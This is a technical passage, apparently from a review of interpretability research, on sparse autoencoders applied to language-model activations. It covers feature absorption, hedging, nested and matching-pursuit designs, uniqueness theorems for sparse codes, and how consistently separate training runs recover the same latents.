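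This is absorption, as in the French contract example. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, coined the term and proved that an L1 penalty pushes an SAE towards it smoothly. Let δ go from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). The encoder direction for "animal" is u − δv, and the elephant atom is v + δu. On an elephant, the two latents have the values 1 − δ and 1, and the reconstruction is

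(1 − δ)u + (v + δu) = u + v

This is exact for every δ, while the expected sum of the latent values, 0.15 + 0.05(2 − δ), falls steadily from 0.25 to 0.20 as δ rises from 0 to 1. In the proof, the elephant atom can be longer than one, so absorption lowers the sum slightly more than it would in many SAEs. With atoms of length one, the elephant latent needs a value of 1.41 and the sum falls only to 0.22, so the incentive for absorption is weaker but still present.

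The proof compares solutions within one family and doesn't show that training reaches δ = 1, so Chanin and colleagues also trained small SAEs with four latents on artificial data with four perpendicular features. When the features were independent, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. When a specific feature occurred only together with a more general one, the SAE absorbed the general feature into the specific one but still recovered the two unrelated features.

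Absorption can occur even when the hierarchy is imperfect. When the specific feature occurred without the general one 5% of the time, absorption was partial, and the general feature's latent activated at 0.67 instead of 1 when both features were present. Varying the strength of the general feature also caused partial absorption, with its latent at 0.22 when both features had strength 1. An SAE with a fixed limit on active latents and no L1 penalty showed absorption too, because a latent it doesn't need for one feature can be used to reduce error elsewhere.

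### Absorption in language models

To look for absorption in a real model, Chanin and colleagues prompted Gemma-2-2B to give the first letters of words. This task has known answers, and every latent for a particular word falls under a more general feature, such as "starts with S". They trained linear classifiers, called probes, to find the direction for each letter, and no SAE's latents matched the probes' accuracy.

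In an SAE at layer 3 with about 16,000 latents, one latent appeared to detect words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81 (1 would mean no misses and no false alarms). It was off for the word "short", although a probe for the same property classified that word correctly. A latent for "short" was active instead. This second latent's atom had a cosine of only 0.12 with the probe's direction, about a fifth of the first latent's, but its value was about five times the first latent's usual value. It therefore added about as much of the "starts with S" direction as the first latent normally would.

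The letter information had moved into the latent for the word "short". Zeroing that latent changed the model's answer far more than zeroing any other, but it had no significant effect when the researchers first removed the part of the latent's atom that lay along the probe's direction.

"A is for Absorption" found absorption in every SAE it tested, including hundreds of Gemma Scope SAEs and smaller sets for Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B. The rate was higher in wider and sparser SAEs. The measured rates are probably underestimates, since a case counted only if the main latents for a letter were completely off and one other latent clearly dominated. But rates for other general concepts could be lower than for spelling, because each letter has thousands of words under it and every latent for a single word could absorb the letter feature.

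### Nested dictionaries

Matryoshka SAEs counter absorption because each nested dictionary has to reconstruct the activation by itself. Suppose the inner dictionary contains only the "animal" latent. If that latent is off for an elephant, the inner reconstruction is zero and its squared error is 2, whereas a latent value of 1 reduces the error to 1. With elephants on 5% of tokens, absorption would add 0.05 to the inner dictionary's average error, so training to reduce that error favors keeping the latent on.

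Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) tested this on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained SAEs with 65,536 latents in five nested dictionaries, the smallest with 2,048, on 500 million tokens, and compared them with several other designs, including BatchTopK. The table gives the results for about 40 active latents per token.

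| Measure | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate on first letters | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Average latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

The Matryoshka SAE cut absorption by about 90%, but it explained two percentage points less of the variance and took about 50% longer to train. When more latents were active, the language model's loss was about the same with either kind of SAE in place, so the extra reconstruction error did little harm to its predictions.

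The Matryoshka SAE's atoms also had less in common. Small SAEs trained on the atoms explained 55% of the variance among those of a BatchTopK SAE with 36,864 latents, but 42% among those of a Matryoshka SAE of the same size. The lower figure suggests that fewer of the Matryoshka SAE's atoms are blends of the same underlying parts.

In a smaller model trained on children's stories, for example, an SAE with 300 latents had one that was active on words such as "she", "girl" and "Lily". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer responded to "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had both a "Lily" latent and a general one that still responded to "Lily".

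*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* points out, however, that nesting doesn't guarantee the same general latents across training runs or levels of sparsity.

### Choosing latents one at a time

Another approach changes the encoder. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, built an SAE around matching pursuit, an old algorithm that chooses atoms one by one. It starts with the whole activation as the remainder r and repeats three steps:

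1. Find the atom a with the largest dot product with r.
2. Use that dot product as the latent's value.
3. Subtract the atom's contribution, so that the new remainder is r − (a·r)a.

In the French contract example, the one-pass encoder counts "legal" twice and leaves an error of 65.7% with two latents. Matching pursuit also starts with the atom that blends French and legal, but it subtracts that atom's contribution before choosing again. It then chooses "formal", which leaves an error of 3.0%, the lowest possible with two latents.

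Subtraction prevents double counting because the new remainder is always perpendicular to the atom just used:

a · (r − (a·r)a) = a·r − a·r = 0

The algorithm suits hierarchies if each specific feature is perpendicular to the general feature above it. Earlier work cited by Costa and colleagues suggests that this is common. After the algorithm subtracts the "animal" feature from the activation for an elephant, only what distinguishes elephants from other animals remains. Similar features at the same level, such as "elephant" and "rhino", can still overlap.

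The researchers tested this on a tree of 20 features, in which three general features each had three specific ones below them, and varied how much features at the same level overlapped. Ordinary L1 and BatchTopK SAEs showed absorption. Matryoshka SAEs avoided it in some runs, but made related features point slightly away from one another. The matching-pursuit SAE exactly recovered the features when their correlation was 0 or 0.3, and partly recovered them at 0.6. At 0.9, every method did badly. The matching-pursuit SAE still preserved the hierarchy, but got the overlap between related features wrong.

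The comparison has two weaknesses. Costa and colleagues trained their SAEs for 15,000 steps, whereas Bussmann and colleagues used 40,000 on a similar tree, and the shorter training may explain some of the failed Matryoshka runs. Costa and colleagues also trained the other SAEs towards a fixed average sparsity, but let matching pursuit add latents until the remainder was almost zero. Matching pursuit was therefore under little pressure to use fewer latents, and that pressure is what causes absorption.

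Matching pursuit doesn't rule out absorption. If the dictionary contains the blended atom (u + v)/√2, that atom's dot product with an elephant's activation is 1.41, compared with 1 for "animal". Matching pursuit therefore selects the blend, which leaves a remainder of zero, so the "animal" latent stays off.

The tests on real networks measured other properties. On four vision models, the matching-pursuit SAE reconstructed activations better than the other designs at the same sparsity. Running it for more steps never increases its error, whereas a TopK SAE can get worse if it uses more latents than in training. In CLIP, which represents images and captions in one space, ordinary SAEs mostly learned separate latents for images and captions, while the matching-pursuit SAE learned many that responded to both.

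The only language model in the study was a four-layer network trained on children's stories. Error again fell with every added latent. Atoms that were active together overlapped less than in the other SAEs, although atoms across the whole dictionary overlapped more. The researchers didn't measure absorption in any of these real networks.

### Correlated features in a narrow dictionary

Absorption happens when both features have latents, but a different problem arises when the dictionary has room for only one. Suppose an SAE must describe all animals with a single latent, using the same atom to encode and decode, and no offsets. An atom along u reconstructs other animals perfectly but misses v on every elephant, so the average squared error is 0.05.

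Tilting the atom about 17 degrees towards v, to (0.957, 0.290), reduces the average error to 0.035. The reconstruction of a dog now includes a small elephant component, but the improvement on elephants outweighs this added error. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) call this hedging in *Feature Hedging*.

An L1 penalty doesn't prevent this mixing in the case of elephants and animals. Elephants are always animals, so including some of the "elephant" feature in the "animal" latent doesn't make the latent active more often. In a toy experiment where the specific feature was present in a fifth of the general feature's occurrences, the single latent contained about a quarter as much of the specific feature as of the general one.

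Latents can also mix features that aren't in a strict hierarchy. When two features tended to occur together, the latent for one included some of the other unless the L1 penalty was strong enough. When they tended not to occur together, the latent for one included a negative amount of the other, and a stronger penalty didn't help. When the features were independent, the latent was correct, but the SAE's fixed offset contained 0.2 of the missing feature, which was present 20% of the time.

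| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Relationship between the features | One implies the other, at least usually | Any correlation |
| Features with their own latent | Both | Only one |
| Part of the loss responsible | Sparsity | Reconstruction error |
| Effect on the general latent | Its encoder has gaps | Its encoder and atom both contain some of the other feature |
| Effect of a wider dictionary | Usually worse | Better |

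Adding a second latent to the toy SAE eliminated hedging when the features were only correlated. When features form a hierarchy, a second latent replaces hedging with absorption, so changing the width can't solve both problems.

To measure hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training it on 250 million tokens. They also continued training a copy without the new latents on the same number of tokens. If the old atoms had contained parts of features that now had their own latents, training should have removed those parts. They therefore measured how much of the difference between the old atoms in the two SAEs lay in the space spanned by the new atoms, and subtracted the same measurement for 64 random directions.

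On Gemma-2-2B, hedging fell sharply as the dictionary grew from 128 to 65,536 latents, but it never reached zero. The small values at large widths are hard to interpret. Activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and any change to the atoms is likely to lie mostly along the high-variance directions. The change would then overlap more with trained atoms than with random directions, even without hedging.

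One example fits the explanation well. The researchers added a single latent to an SAE with 8,192 latents, and it came to respond to links to style sheets in web page code. The old latent that lost the most in the new latent's direction responded to "rel", an attribute often used in such links.

### Balancing the two errors

The inner dictionaries of a Matryoshka SAE are narrow, so they are prone to hedging. In the elephant example, training also favors tilting the atom of a one-latent inner dictionary by 17 degrees. According to Chanin and colleagues, Matryoshka SAEs therefore reduce absorption but increase hedging.

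They also propose balancing absorption against hedging. Absorption adds a negative amount of the specific feature to the general latent's encoder and hedging adds a positive amount, so the right balance could make them cancel. They adjusted the balance with a weight β on the inner dictionary's loss, where β = 0 gives an ordinary SAE and β = 1 gives a standard Matryoshka SAE. In a toy model with one general feature and three equally common specific ones, β = 0.25 gave an almost perfect result.

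When the three specific features had different frequencies, no single weight worked for all of them. Even the best compromise left the general latent with slight hedging for the most common feature and slight absorption for the rarest. A language model's features differ far more in frequency, so a perfect balance would probably need many separate weights.

The researchers then trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with five nested dictionaries, weighting each 0.75 times as much as the next larger one. These SAEs did better than ordinary and standard Matryoshka SAEs at detecting concepts with few latents, avoiding splitting, and removing one concept without disturbing others. On a related test of removing misleading associations, such as the one between nursing and women, larger weights worked better. The researchers couldn't explain why the two removal tests gave different results.

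### The shape of the region where a latent is active

The rule that sets most latents to zero also limits which concepts a latent can pick out. In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) argue that each SAE design suits a particular arrangement of concepts and may entirely miss concepts arranged differently.

They treat the rule as a projection, which replaces the encoder's raw output with the nearest point in a set of allowed codes. For ReLU, the allowed codes are those without negative values. For TopK, they are those with at most k latents active. If the raw output is (3, −1, 2, 0.5), the nearest codes are

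ReLU: (3, 0, 2, 0.5)

TopK with k = 1: (3, 0, 0, 0)

A ReLU latent is active when w·x + c is positive, which puts all the activations it responds to on one side of a flat boundary. It can therefore isolate a concept only if a flat boundary separates that concept from everything else, and the same is true of a JumpReLU latent. Suppose the activations for one concept form a cluster and those for another form a ring around it. Any flat boundary with the whole cluster on one side also has part of the ring on that side, so no single latent can be active for the cluster alone.

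A TopK autoencoder keeps only the k latents with the largest raw values. If the encoder has no offsets, doubling an activation doubles every raw value and leaves their order unchanged, so the same latents are kept. The choice of latents therefore depends only on the activation's direction, not its length. Two concepts in the same direction but at different distances from the origin activate the same latents and differ only in those latents' values. A ReLU latent with a suitable threshold could respond to the farther one alone.

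Networks sometimes arrange information in ways that a flat boundary can't separate. Costa and colleagues cite work on a simple copying task in which networks formed "onion-like" representations that no linear classifier could read. It isn't clear how common such arrangements are in large language models.

TopK also assumes that every input needs the same number of latents. With k = 2, a concept that varies along one line needs only one of the two latents, while a concept that varies in five dimensions loses at least three dimensions. BatchTopK relaxes this assumption by keeping the largest latent values across a whole batch of tokens. But a token whose activation has an unusually large norm may get more latents because of that norm, even if it doesn't contain more concepts.

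An encoder could instead measure the distance from an activation to a learned point and turn on a latent only when that distance is small. This would separate the cluster from the ring. But distance is unreliable when concepts add together. If a second concept of length one is also present, the activation moves one unit away from the point, and the latent for the first concept may switch off. The landmark points that Bhalla and colleagues analysed have a similar drawback, because they have to cover combinations of concepts.

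### Neighbouring tokens

An SAE computes each token's code from that token's activation alone. The training loss is an average over tokens, so shuffling the activations in the training data wouldn't change a given SAE's loss. Attention has already brought information from earlier tokens into each activation, but the SAE can't use the similarity between neighbouring activations.

Written as a probability, this amounts to an assumption of independence. Making the total loss L(x₁) + L(x₂) + … as small as possible is the same as making

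exp(−L(x₁)) × exp(−L(x₂)) × …

as large as possible, and a product of separate terms is how probabilities combine for independent events. *Priors in Time* (2026) criticises SAEs for treating tokens as independent when activations are in fact correlated along a text.

A calculation shows how wrong it can be to assume that tokens are independent. Suppose a topic is present on 10% of tokens, in stretches that last 100 tokens on average. Recording where the topic is present would take about 47 bits per hundred tokens if every token were independent. Taking into account whether the topic was present on the previous token reduces this to about 2 bits, because the topic rarely starts or stops.

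A standard SAE has to use an active latent to represent the topic at every token, as it does for the always-on components that Sun and colleagues studied. This favours merging the topic into latents for individual words, just as "starts with S" merged into "short".

Temporal SAEs address this by encouraging latents to stay similar from one token to the next. The simplest way to do so is to add a charge for change to the loss, where zₜ is the code for token t and μ sets the size of the charge:

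μ‖zₜ − zₜ₋₁‖²

A latent that switches on with the value 1 and later switches off incurs a total penalty of 2μ, whether it was active for one token or a hundred. The penalty per active token is therefore a hundred times smaller for a topic that lasts a hundred tokens than for a feature that lasts one. This favors latents for topics and writing styles, but discourages latents for brief features, such as a negation or a spelling error. Applying the penalty to only some of the latents would avoid this, but researchers would have to decide in advance how many features are slow.

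Another option is to predict each activation from the preceding tokens and use the sparse code only for the prediction error. The code would then represent what is new at each token. The predicted part would be a dense vector of d numbers that would still need its own explanation.

### Does a repair remove the loss or move it?

Bussmann and colleagues conclude that the problems of large SAEs are not fundamental and come from short-sighted training objectives, but Chanin and colleagues describe absorption as a fundamental limitation of sparse feature extraction. The toy models mostly support Bussmann and colleagues. The features in these models are single perpendicular directions, so an SAE with the correct atoms would reconstruct every activation exactly. The SAE's form therefore allows the correct solution, even though training favors a different one under the objective used. Weighting the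 nested losses brought the result close to the correct solution without changing the SAE's form.

On Gemma-2-2B, changing the objective mostly reduced one fault while worsening another. When Bussmann and colleagues gave more weight to the larger dictionaries, the language model's loss with the SAE in place matched its loss with a BatchTopK SAE, but absorption got worse. Using three nested dictionaries instead of five had a similar effect. Using ten reduced absorption slightly but worsened the model's predictions and made the latents harder to label.

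Trading one kind of loss for another may still change the total. Losing two percentage points of variance explained seems minor next to a 90% reduction in absorption. But Bussmann and colleagues didn't measure hedging, which has no common scale with absorption or variance explained, so nobody can add the three to see whether the total loss fell.

The improvement also depends on the features tested. The absorption scores come from first-letter features, where the hierarchy is especially clear. Bussmann and colleagues also tested SAEs on models trained only on chess or Othello, where researchers can compare the latents with known facts about the board. On these models, Matryoshka SAEs did no better than the other designs, and slightly worse with 150 or more active latents. The chess model's activations have only 512 dimensions, so its results may not apply to large language models.

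## Is there one correct decomposition to recover?

Saying that an SAE has split, absorbed or missed a feature assumes that the feature was there to find. That assumption can fail if several sparse codes fit the activations equally well. In the contract example, suppose a French contract written informally gives the activation (2, 4, 0). This equals 2 times the "French" atom plus 4 times the "legal" atom, but it also equals 3.33 times the atom that blends the two plus 1.33 times the "legal" atom. Both codes are exact and use two latents, so this activation doesn't determine whether the "French" latent should be on. Deciding that would require other evidence, such as which combinations occur in other texts or which directions the model's later layers use.

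### When does an activation have only one sparse code?

A classical guarantee depends on the mutual coherence μ, the largest absolute cosine between two different atoms. If

μ < 1/(2k − 1)

then no activation has two different exact codes with at most k active latents each.

To see why, suppose two such codes give the same activation, and subtract one from the other. The difference v has at most 2k nonzero entries, and the atoms weighted by those entries add up to zero. Let vᵢ be the entry with the largest absolute value. Taking the dot product of the sum with atom i gives

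|vᵢ| ≤ μ · (the sum of the other |vⱼ|) ≤ μ(2k − 1)|vᵢ|

If μ(2k − 1) is below one, vᵢ must be zero, so the two codes are the same.

The contract dictionary has a coherence of 0.8, the cosine between the "legal" atom and the blend. This is below the limit of 1 for one active latent but above the limit of 1/3 for two.

For a dictionary of realistic size, the condition is impossible to meet. With d = 4,096 dimensions, m = 65,536 atoms and k = 64 active latents, μ has to be below 1/127, or 0.0079. But the Welch bound, which applies to every dictionary, gives

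μ ≥ √((m − d) / (d(m − 1))) = √(61,440 / (4,096 × 65,535)) ≈ 0.0151

The bound holds because the m atoms share only d dimensions. Their cosines form an m × m matrix with rank at most d and ones on the diagonal, so it has at most d nonzero eigenvalues, which add up to m. The sum of the squared eigenvalues is then at least m²/d, and it equals the sum of all the squared cosines. Subtracting the m ones on the diagonal and dividing by the m(m − 1) other entries gives an average squared cosine of at least (m − d)/(d(m − 1)). The largest cosine between two different atoms, in absolute value, is at least the square root of this average.

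Even a dictionary that reached the Welch bound would guarantee unique codes only up to 33 active latents. If the dictionary's directions were random, the largest cosine between any two of them would be about 0.1, which would guarantee unique codes only up to 5 active latents.

The codes can still be unambiguous when the condition fails. The proof allows for the worst case, in which the overlaps with all 127 other atoms add up in the same direction, but in most dictionaries many of those overlaps would cancel.

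### Milder guarantees for random dictionaries

If the atoms are random directions, any 4,096 of them are linearly independent with probability one. Two different codes with 64 active latents each therefore can't give the same activation, because subtracting one from the other would give a combination of at most 128 atoms that adds up to zero. They could still give nearly the same activation, which matters because SAEs only reconstruct activations approximately.

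The restricted isometry property rules this out. Let D be the matrix whose columns are the atoms, so that Dz is the sum of the atoms weighted by the code z. The property requires

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for some small δ and every z with a limited number of nonzero entries. Applied to the difference between two codes, it means that different codes give activations about as far apart as the codes themselves.

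A random dictionary has this property with high probability if d is larger than a constant times k · ln(m/k). Here k · ln(m/k) is 64 × ln 1,024, or about 444, and d is about nine times that. This suggests that a random dictionary of this size would have the property, but does not prove it, because the constant depends on δ.

The result is only a rough guide for trained SAEs, whose atoms aren't random. For example, the atoms for the days of the week form a ring. Trained SAEs also often have pairs of nearly opposite atoms. If two atoms are exactly opposite, the mutual coherence is 1, and adding the same amount to both of their latents leaves the reconstruction unchanged.

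Reconstruction error weakens the guarantee further. If two codes both reconstruct an activation to within ε, their reconstructions are at most 2ε apart, so the codes are at most 2ε/√(1 − δ) apart. For an SAE that misses 15% of the variance, the two codes could differ by as much as 77% of an activation's typical distance from the mean, even if δ were zero.

These guarantees also take the dictionary as given, whereas an SAE has to learn it.

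### One dictionary, two encoders

Different training runs can produce different codes even if they learn the same dictionary. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) prove that with some dictionaries, for any encoder that activates at most k latents, another such encoder gives exactly the same reconstructions but activates different latents on some inputs.

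They build such a dictionary by hand. Its first k atoms are perpendicular to one another. Two more atoms lie in the plane of the last two of these, for example at (0.89, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.89). All the remaining atoms lie in the k-dimensional space spanned by the first k. An encoder can reproduce the point (3, 3) in that plane with values of 3 and 3 on the two perpendicular atoms, or 2.24 and 2.24 on the two slanted ones.

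The theorem shows that such dictionaries exist, but not that SAEs learn them. All the atoms in the construction lie in a k-dimensional space, so with k = 64 they would cover only 64 of 4,096 dimensions and reconstruct most activations badly. The second encoder may need negative values, which ordinary latents can't take. For example, it needs coefficients of 1.49 and −0.75 to reproduce the point (1, 0) with the slanted atoms. Nelson and colleagues describe the result as well known in research on sparse coding.

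### Conditions that restore uniqueness

A second theorem in the same work gives conditions under which two SAEs must nearly agree:

- Both SAEs reconstruct almost every activation closely.
- The restricted isometry property holds for the atoms active on any two inputs taken together. This is much weaker than requiring it for every possible combination of atoms.
- Latents occur in varied combinations. For example, each latent must sometimes be the only one that two inputs have in common.
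- For each set of active latents, the values vary freely enough to fill a region with volume.

Under these conditions, the dictionaries and codes of the two SAEs match, except for the order and signs of the latents. Any remaining differences shrink to zero as the reconstruction error does. After the paper's acceptance, Nelson and colleagues translated the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. In doing so, they found that their original version of the last condition was too weak, so they replaced it.

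The condition on combinations fails for features in a hierarchy. If two texts both activate "elephant", they also both activate "animal", so "elephant" is never the only latent they share. A code with full absorption avoids this problem, so two SAEs could meet the conditions and agree perfectly even though neither one's "animal" latent activates on elephants.

The condition on values can fail for curved shapes. If an SAE uses two latents to reconstruct a circle of fixed radius, their values follow a curve, which has no area. Nelson and colleagues consider such cases pathological, but language models contain circles and helices, so such cases may be common.

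*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) proves a theorem that gives stronger support for a single correct decomposition. The theorem assumes that the linear representation hypothesis holds exactly, with M features of which at most K are present at once, and that the feature directions satisfy the lower half of the restricted isometry property. It also assumes that every combination of K features can occur, with sufficiently varied strengths. Under these assumptions, no other dictionary of this kind can describe the activations exactly with fewer than K active latents. A smaller dictionary can describe them exactly only if some inputs need at least 2K active latents.

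The theorem doesn't rule out a larger dictionary with the same K, and nobody knows M for a real model. The assumption about combinations is also strong. With 65,536 features and 64 present at a time, there are about 10²¹⁹ combinations, and many of them would include a feature for elephants but not the one for animals. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that one could read such a strong conclusion as evidence against the hypothesis.

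### Can a better design make runs agree?

Nelson and colleagues tested three changes to the TopK SAE. They let latents take negative values, so that one atom can replace two that point in opposite directions. They added a penalty that pushes atoms that are active together towards satisfying the restricted isometry property. They replaced the encoder with one that refines its code over five steps.

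With all three changes, separate runs on synthetic activations with 4,096 known directions in 768 dimensions learned almost identical atoms. The average cosine between matched atoms was 0.999, compared with 0.606 for ordinary TopK. But the comparison put the ordinary SAE at a disadvantage. The synthetic features were negative about half the time, and an ordinary SAE of the same width doesn't have enough atoms to represent each feature's positive and negative directions separately.

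The results on Pythia-160M were less clear. With 40 active latents, the codes of two ordinary TopK SAEs overlapped by the equivalent of about 23 shared latents on a typical input. Allowing negative values raised this to about 31 but slightly worsened reconstruction. Adding the refined encoder gave the lowest reconstruction error but reduced the overlap to about 22. Nelson and colleagues suspect that training is the main remaining obstacle, since the encoder is now flexible enough.

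### Several best solutions, or a bad one?

Two training runs can find different solutions because several are equally good, or because at least one run stopped at a solution that wasn't the best. Longer or better training can help only in the second case. When several solutions are equally good, researchers have to change the objective or use other information to choose between them.

Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) analyse both problems in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They assume that the linear representation hypothesis holds and that features are rare enough for at most one, on average, to be present at a time. The loss is then approximately a sum of separate errors, one for each feature.

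If there are more latents than features, many different solutions can bring this approximate loss to zero. In one synthetic test with four features, training reached almost zero loss without finding any of the four directions. But the approximation leaves out combinations of features, which the uniqueness proofs rely on. Real SAEs also typically have dozens of latents active on each token, so the result may exaggerate how ambiguous their task is.

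Their example of a bad solution uses two perpendicular features, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and an SAE with two latents, only one of which can be active at a time. Suppose latent 2 is dead, meaning it never activates, and latent 1 has the value 1 for both features. The best atom for latent 1 is then halfway between them, at (0.5, 0.5). The squared error is 0.5 for each feature, or 1 in total, while the correct solution, with one latent per feature, has no error.

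Changing only the encoder or only the atoms can't reduce the loss. Changing both for latent 1 doesn't help either, because a single atom can reproduce only one direction. The loss falls only if latent 2 starts to activate, but ordinary training gives it no signal to change while it is inactive. Tang and colleagues use such cases to explain why resetting dead latents during training helps. They also propose fixing some latents to known feature directions. This improved recovery of the other features, but it requires researchers to know some directions beforehand.

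Runs can also differ because they were trained on too little data. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) prove that, as the total amount of data grows, an SAE trained on a random fraction of it eventually finds the same features as one trained on all of it. The proof assumes that training gets close to the best solution and that every best solution has the same features, so more data doesn't solve non-uniqueness.

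### Do separate training runs find the same latents?

The most direct evidence comes from training SAEs on the same activations with different random initial weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) paired each latent in one SAE with a latent in another to maximize the average cosine similarity, once using the encoder directions and once using the atoms. A latent counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

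By this standard, two SAEs with about 131,000 latents, trained on a layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their latents. Two SAEs with 32,768 latents, trained on Pythia-160M, shared 42%. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of a typical run's latents appeared in none of the other eight.

Many of the unshared latents were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 out of 1 at identifying texts that activate it. The latent paired with it in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 to it and a completely different label. A single SAE can therefore miss concepts that another run would find.

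The overlap fell with more latents or more active latents, and rose with longer training. SAEs trained with an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs at similar sparsity. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives one useful way to divide up activation space, not a complete list of the features the model truly uses.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, examined the latents that don't recur. They trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on layer 7 of GPT-2, using the same data in the same order. They counted a latent as recurring in another run if that run had any atom whose cosine similarity with it was at least 0.7. This test is easier to pass than Paulo and Belrose's because the encoder directions don't have to match. They call a latent stable if it recurred in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it recurred in at most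 5%.

On average, a latent recurred in about 75% of the other runs. The table shows how the results depended on the design.

| Design | Active latents | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 3.8% | 60.2% |

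The unstable latents mattered less. They were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, so Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable latents for every stable one. Removing the stable ones still harmed reconstruction and the model's predictions much more. The labels also differed, with "substring" appearing in 39% of those for unstable latents and 11% of those for stable ones, and "phrase" in 4% and 32%.

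The unstable atoms of different runs also occupied roughly the same subspace. The main directions of one run's unstable atoms captured a second run's unstable atoms almost as well as the second run's own main directions did. This suggests that the runs divide the same subspace differently. But the unstable atoms effectively spread over about 60% of the activation's dimensions, so sharing a subspace still leaves a great deal undetermined.

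A synthetic test shows how this can happen. Gerasimov and colleagues placed 80 features in general directions in a 32-dimensional space and 20 more in a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 in nearly every run, while the latents for the 20 recurred only about a quarter of the time. The 20 features exist, but the activations don't contain enough information for an SAE to separate them. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that this explains every unstable latent, and some instability has other causes, such as a dominant principal component or the many equivalent tilings of a curve.

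More training reduced the unstable share, but it levelled off at about 8%, even after 10 billion tokens. Combining runs helped more, though it requires training several SAEs first. The researchers collected atoms from these SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and used the 16,384 most recurrent ones to initialize a new SAE. After brief further training, the new SAE explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one and had far fewer unstable latents.

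### More data and larger dictionaries

Ghosh and colleagues used Paulo and Belrose's stricter test to compare SAEs trained on small amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens. For BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, the share of matching latents rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 17% with 25 million and 29% with 50 million. With 25 million tokens, reconstruction was already close to that of the full SAE, so good reconstruction is weak evidence that the latents have stopped changing.

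Most latents had a recognisable partner much earlier. With 5 million tokens, pairing by encoder and pairing by atom gave the same partner for 67% of latents, but the average cosine between paired atoms was only 0.45. These figures may overstate the agreement between independent runs. In two of Ghosh and colleagues' three example pairs, the two latents have the same position in their dictionaries, which would be very unlikely unless the SAEs started from the same random weights.

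Peng and colleagues offer a more optimistic account of why SAEs differ. They prove that, under their assumptions and with suitable sparsity, a dictionary too small to hold every feature still recovers the most common ones, and recovers more of them as it gets wider. Two SAEs of different sizes should then share the common features and differ on the rarer ones. But the guarantee is weak: if the i-th most common feature has frequency proportional to i⁻², the number of features guaranteed grows only as the square root of the dictionary's width. In simulations, SAEs recovered many more features than the proof guarantees.

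They tested this on two models that turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the atoms in SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match in every larger SAE they trained, up to 131,072 latents. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26 to 59% of their atoms, while principal components from the same collections usually shared none and never more than 15%. This is good evidence that SAEs find some structure that doesn't depend on the dataset. The result may not hold for the activations of single tokens inside a language model, where the low rates of agreement were measured.

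In the same experiments, a latent for words beginning with "a" became worse at detecting them as the SAE grew, then improved again in the largest SAEs. The dip disappeared when the smaller SAEs had as many active latents as the largest. Some absorption may therefore come from allowing too few active latents, not from the SAE's width.

### How much of a score could a random dictionary get?

If SAEs recover real features, they should easily beat SAEs whose main parts are random. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) first tested recovery on synthetic activations with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 present at a time. When all features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a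 cosine similarity above 0.8 with any atom. The TopK SAE, by contrast, recovered 99.9% of the features.

Ambiguity in the activations can't be the main reason the other three designs failed, because one design found the correct decomposition. The other three also hadn't found equally good alternatives, since an ideal search using the true features would have left almost no error.

However, the test was much harder than a typical SAE's task. Here k · ln(m/k) is about 101, slightly more than the 100 dimensions, whereas in the earlier example the number of dimensions was nine times k · ln(m/k). The 20 features present also interfere so much that dozens of absent features would have a larger dot product with the activation than a typical present feature. A simple encoder would therefore struggle to choose the right latents even with the true dictionary.

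When some features were far more common than others, TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other designs recovered 7 to 9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common, which fits Peng and colleagues' prediction that SAEs recover common features first.

Korznikov and colleagues then trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on Gemma-2-2B. One baseline kept the atoms at their random starting directions and trained only the encoder. Another kept the encoder's directions random and trained the atoms and thresholds. A third, "soft-frozen" baseline let the atoms move but kept each atom's cosine with its own random starting direction at 0.8 or higher.

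The soft-frozen SAEs came close to the fully trained ones. With about 160 active latents, their automatic labels scored 0.88, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained SAEs. On average across the comparisons, they scored 0.69 compared with 0.72 at detecting a known concept with a single latent, and 0.73 compared with 0.72 at editing one fact while preserving others. The soft-frozen JumpReLU SAE explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for the fully trained version.

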